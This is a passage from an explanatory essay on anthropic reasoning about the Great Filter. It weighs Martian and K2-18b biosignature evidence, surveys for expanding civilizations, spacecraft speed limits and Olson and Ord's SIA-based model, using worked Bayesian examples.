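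### Two possible signs of life

The best Martian candidate is Sapphire Canyon, a rock core that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled from the Bright Angel mudstone formation in 2024. JPL, which manages the rover, reported in *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) that the rock has spots containing two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. The minerals seem to have formed when the sediment exchanged electrons with organic matter. On Earth, microbes get energy from such reactions.

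The same minerals can form without life through sustained heat, acidity or reactions with organic compounds. The rocks show no sign of the first two, and nobody knows whether the organic compounds there could have produced the minerals at low temperatures. The mission's scientists consider a lifeless origin less likely but can't rule it out. Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that rover data have since confirmed large carbon-based molecules in the formation. These could also have formed without life, and Inyama (2026), in *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, notes that only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question.

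Bringing Martian samples to Earth will take years. NASA ended its sample-return mission in 2025 after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. Smith (2026), in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*, reports that a team will spend 2027 studying cheaper ways to retrieve the samples. China plans to return its own Martian samples in 2031. Even if a sample contained fossil microbes, scientists would have to show that they were unrelated to life on Earth. Meteorites travel between the two planets, so life could have started once and spread, in which case the fossils would not show that life starts easily.

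The second candidate is K2-18b, an exoplanet about 8.6 times as massive as Earth. In 2023 and 2025, astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope reported possible traces of dimethyl sulfide in its atmosphere. On Earth, this gas comes mainly from living things, especially marine plankton. Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues (2025), in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, added four observations of the planet passing in front of its star. They found only a marginal signal, below three sigma in every analysis and below about two sigma unless they assumed a strong haze. Their chemical models also suggest that dimethyl sulfide might form without life in a deep, hydrogen-rich atmosphere.

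*Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) calls the statistical evidence for the gas highly disputed. One worry is that the signal is noise or an instrumental fault. To check this, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026), in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, searched the mid-infrared spectra of ten planets for more than 150 substances. They found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar planets but not on the other seven, which are too hot or too large to be habitable. An instrumental fault should have affected all ten, so they think the signal probably comes from molecules, but they can't tell which ones. Three substances fit K2-18b's spectrum reasonably well in all five versions of the data they tried: dimethyl sulfide, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane.

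Neither candidate should change the estimated probability of a late filter much yet. Suppose the Martian spots are three times as likely if Mars once had independent life as if it didn't. In the earlier example, without SIA, the spots raise the probability of such life from 8% to 21%, but raise the probability of a late filter only from 10% to 12%. With SIA, the probability of such life rises from 20% to 43%, but a late filter was already almost certain.

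### Searching for expanding civilizations

In Olson and Ord's model, a survey that finds no expanding civilizations doesn't change the estimate of q, the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand. The number of visible civilizations depends on γ × q, the rate at which expanding ones appear. A survey can show that this product is low, but not whether it is low because few civilizations reach our stage or because few of those expand.

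The survey does change the estimate of v, the practical top speed. Before any survey, SIA divides the prior probability of each speed by v³. But if expansion is slow, light runs far ahead of the spacecraft, and many civilizations should be visible that haven't reached us. Olson calculates that the expected number is

1/v³ − 1

The expected number of visible civilisations is 999 if they expand at a tenth of the speed of light and about 0.4 if they expand at nine tenths. The probability of seeing none is v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, which gives 0.1% at the lower speed and 73% at the higher. A complete survey that found none would therefore favour the higher speed by 729 to 1, exactly cancelling the weight that SIA adds to the lower speed.

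For an incomplete survey, let d be the share of visible expanding civilizations that it would have detected. If it finds none, the prior on v becomes

P(v) → P(v) ÷ [v³ + d × (1 − v³)]

This is the original division by v³ when d is 0, and it leaves the prior unchanged when d is 1 because the denominator is then 1. The table starts from even odds between the two speeds.

| Share the survey would detect, d | Odds of 0.1 over 0.9 of light speed |
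|---|---|
| 0 | 729 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 365 to 1 |
| 1% | 67 to 1 |
| 10% | 7 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 100% | even |

A survey that would detect only one visible civilization in a hundred could thus remove most of the shift. The largest of the infrared searches described earlier covered 19,617 nearby galaxies, out of about a hundred billion in the observable universe. If d is roughly the share of galaxies searched, it is about two in ten million, and the odds stay at 729 to 1. Halving the odds would take a search of about 100 million galaxies, including very distant ones.

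Existing data may be more informative than this suggests. A civilization that rebuilt thousands of neighbouring galaxies might look strange enough for astronomers to notice without searching for it. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanding civilizations current observations would have revealed, but the strength of their prediction about speed depends on that number.

Without SIA, even a complete, empty survey would hardly change either estimate, given how uncertain the rate of human-stage civilizations is.

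Under SIA, finding an expanding civilization would also leave q unchanged, although we could infer v from the shape of the region it occupied. The exception is for anyone who thinks it possible that no civilization ever expands. Suppose you initially give that possibility 1% and otherwise expect half of all human-stage civilizations to expand, at half the speed of light. If the rate of human-stage civilizations could be as high as 10⁴ in Olson and Ord's units, SIA reduces the chance that expansion ever happens to about one in 8,000. A complete survey that found no expanding civilizations would reduce it to about one in 64,000. A single confirmed sighting would rule out the possibility that none expand and return our own chance of expanding to one in two. That would be excellent news about our prospects, even if the civilization later became a danger to us.

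### How fast spacecraft can fly

The preference for low speeds is a prediction about engineering, so Olson and Ord offer it as a test of SIA. Their example is Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to a nearby star at a fifth of the speed of light. If SIA is right, they expect the project to meet unforeseen difficulties and its target speed to be close to the limit for any civilization. If the project succeeded easily and suggested that much faster craft were possible, something would be wrong with SIA or with their cosmology.

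Work on Starshot had largely stopped by 2025 without a launch. Ambitious space projects often run out of money, and this is about as likely whether spacecraft can reach 0.9 of light speed or can't exceed 0.1, so the halt doesn't count as a successful prediction for SIA. Relevant evidence would be a technical result, such as proof that no possible material survives the acceleration or that interstellar dust destroys anything travelling so fast.

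A successful launch would not have been decisive either, because a probe that weighs a few grams and flies past its target doesn't have to brake, mine raw materials or build copies of itself. The model's v is the speed of craft that can do all of this on journeys between galaxies.

Suppose engineers showed convincingly that such craft can reach 0.9 of light speed. Someone who starts with even odds on the two speeds would have given this result a probability of one half without SIA, but only 1 in 730 with it. If that person had been 90% confident in SIA and the surrounding model, their confidence should fall to about 2%. The prediction of greater extinction risk would also lose most of its support, as Olson and Ord acknowledge.

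However, the test works only for someone who has practically ruled out a total late filter. Suppose again that there is a 1% prior probability that no civilization ever expands, this time because a catastrophe always comes first. Speed makes no difference in that universe because no civilization takes up any space. SIA favours that universe so strongly that the probability of the lower speed rises from 50% to only 50.4%, instead of 99.9%. Fast spacecraft would then be unsurprising and would not be evidence against SIA.

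Evidence that civilizations can expand quickly would lead a committed follower of SIA to conclude that expansion probably never happens. If the expansion speed v is known to be 0.1, SIA makes the universal catastrophe about 64 times as probable as a universe where half of all civilizations expand. If v is known to be 0.9, the catastrophe is about 47,000 times as probable, because faster expansion would have left much less room for civilizations like ours. A 1% difference in priors could therefore determine whether the same engineering result leads someone to abandon the doomsday forecast or believe it more firmly.

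### If we expand ourselves

Only success can reverse the pessimism about q in Olson and Ord's model. They call the day on which humanity launches a lasting cosmic expansion "E-Day". The probability of reaching it is q, so the update multiplies by q and cancels the earlier division:

[P(q) ÷ q] × q = P(q)

In the earlier example with even odds between q = 0.5 and q = 0.001, SIA lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.002. Reaching E-Day is 500 times as likely if q = 0.5, so if we reached it, the odds would return to even and the average to 0.25. The estimate would then apply only to other civilizations, because we would already know what happened to us.

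Someone who rejects SIA would end up more optimistic about those others, because without the earlier division by q, the same success makes the higher value 500 times as likely and raises the average to almost 0.5.

We could get part of the reassurance before E-Day, because getting past one independent obstacle should cancel the shift for that obstacle. In the earlier example, the chance of survival is 0.9 or 0.1, and a survivor's chance of expanding is 0.5 or 0.001. Under SIA, our chance of expanding is about 1 in 2,800. If we survive until we have the technology, the two survival rates become equally likely again, and our chance of expanding from there is about 1 in 500. We would then remain pessimistic only about what stops civilizations that already have the means to leave.
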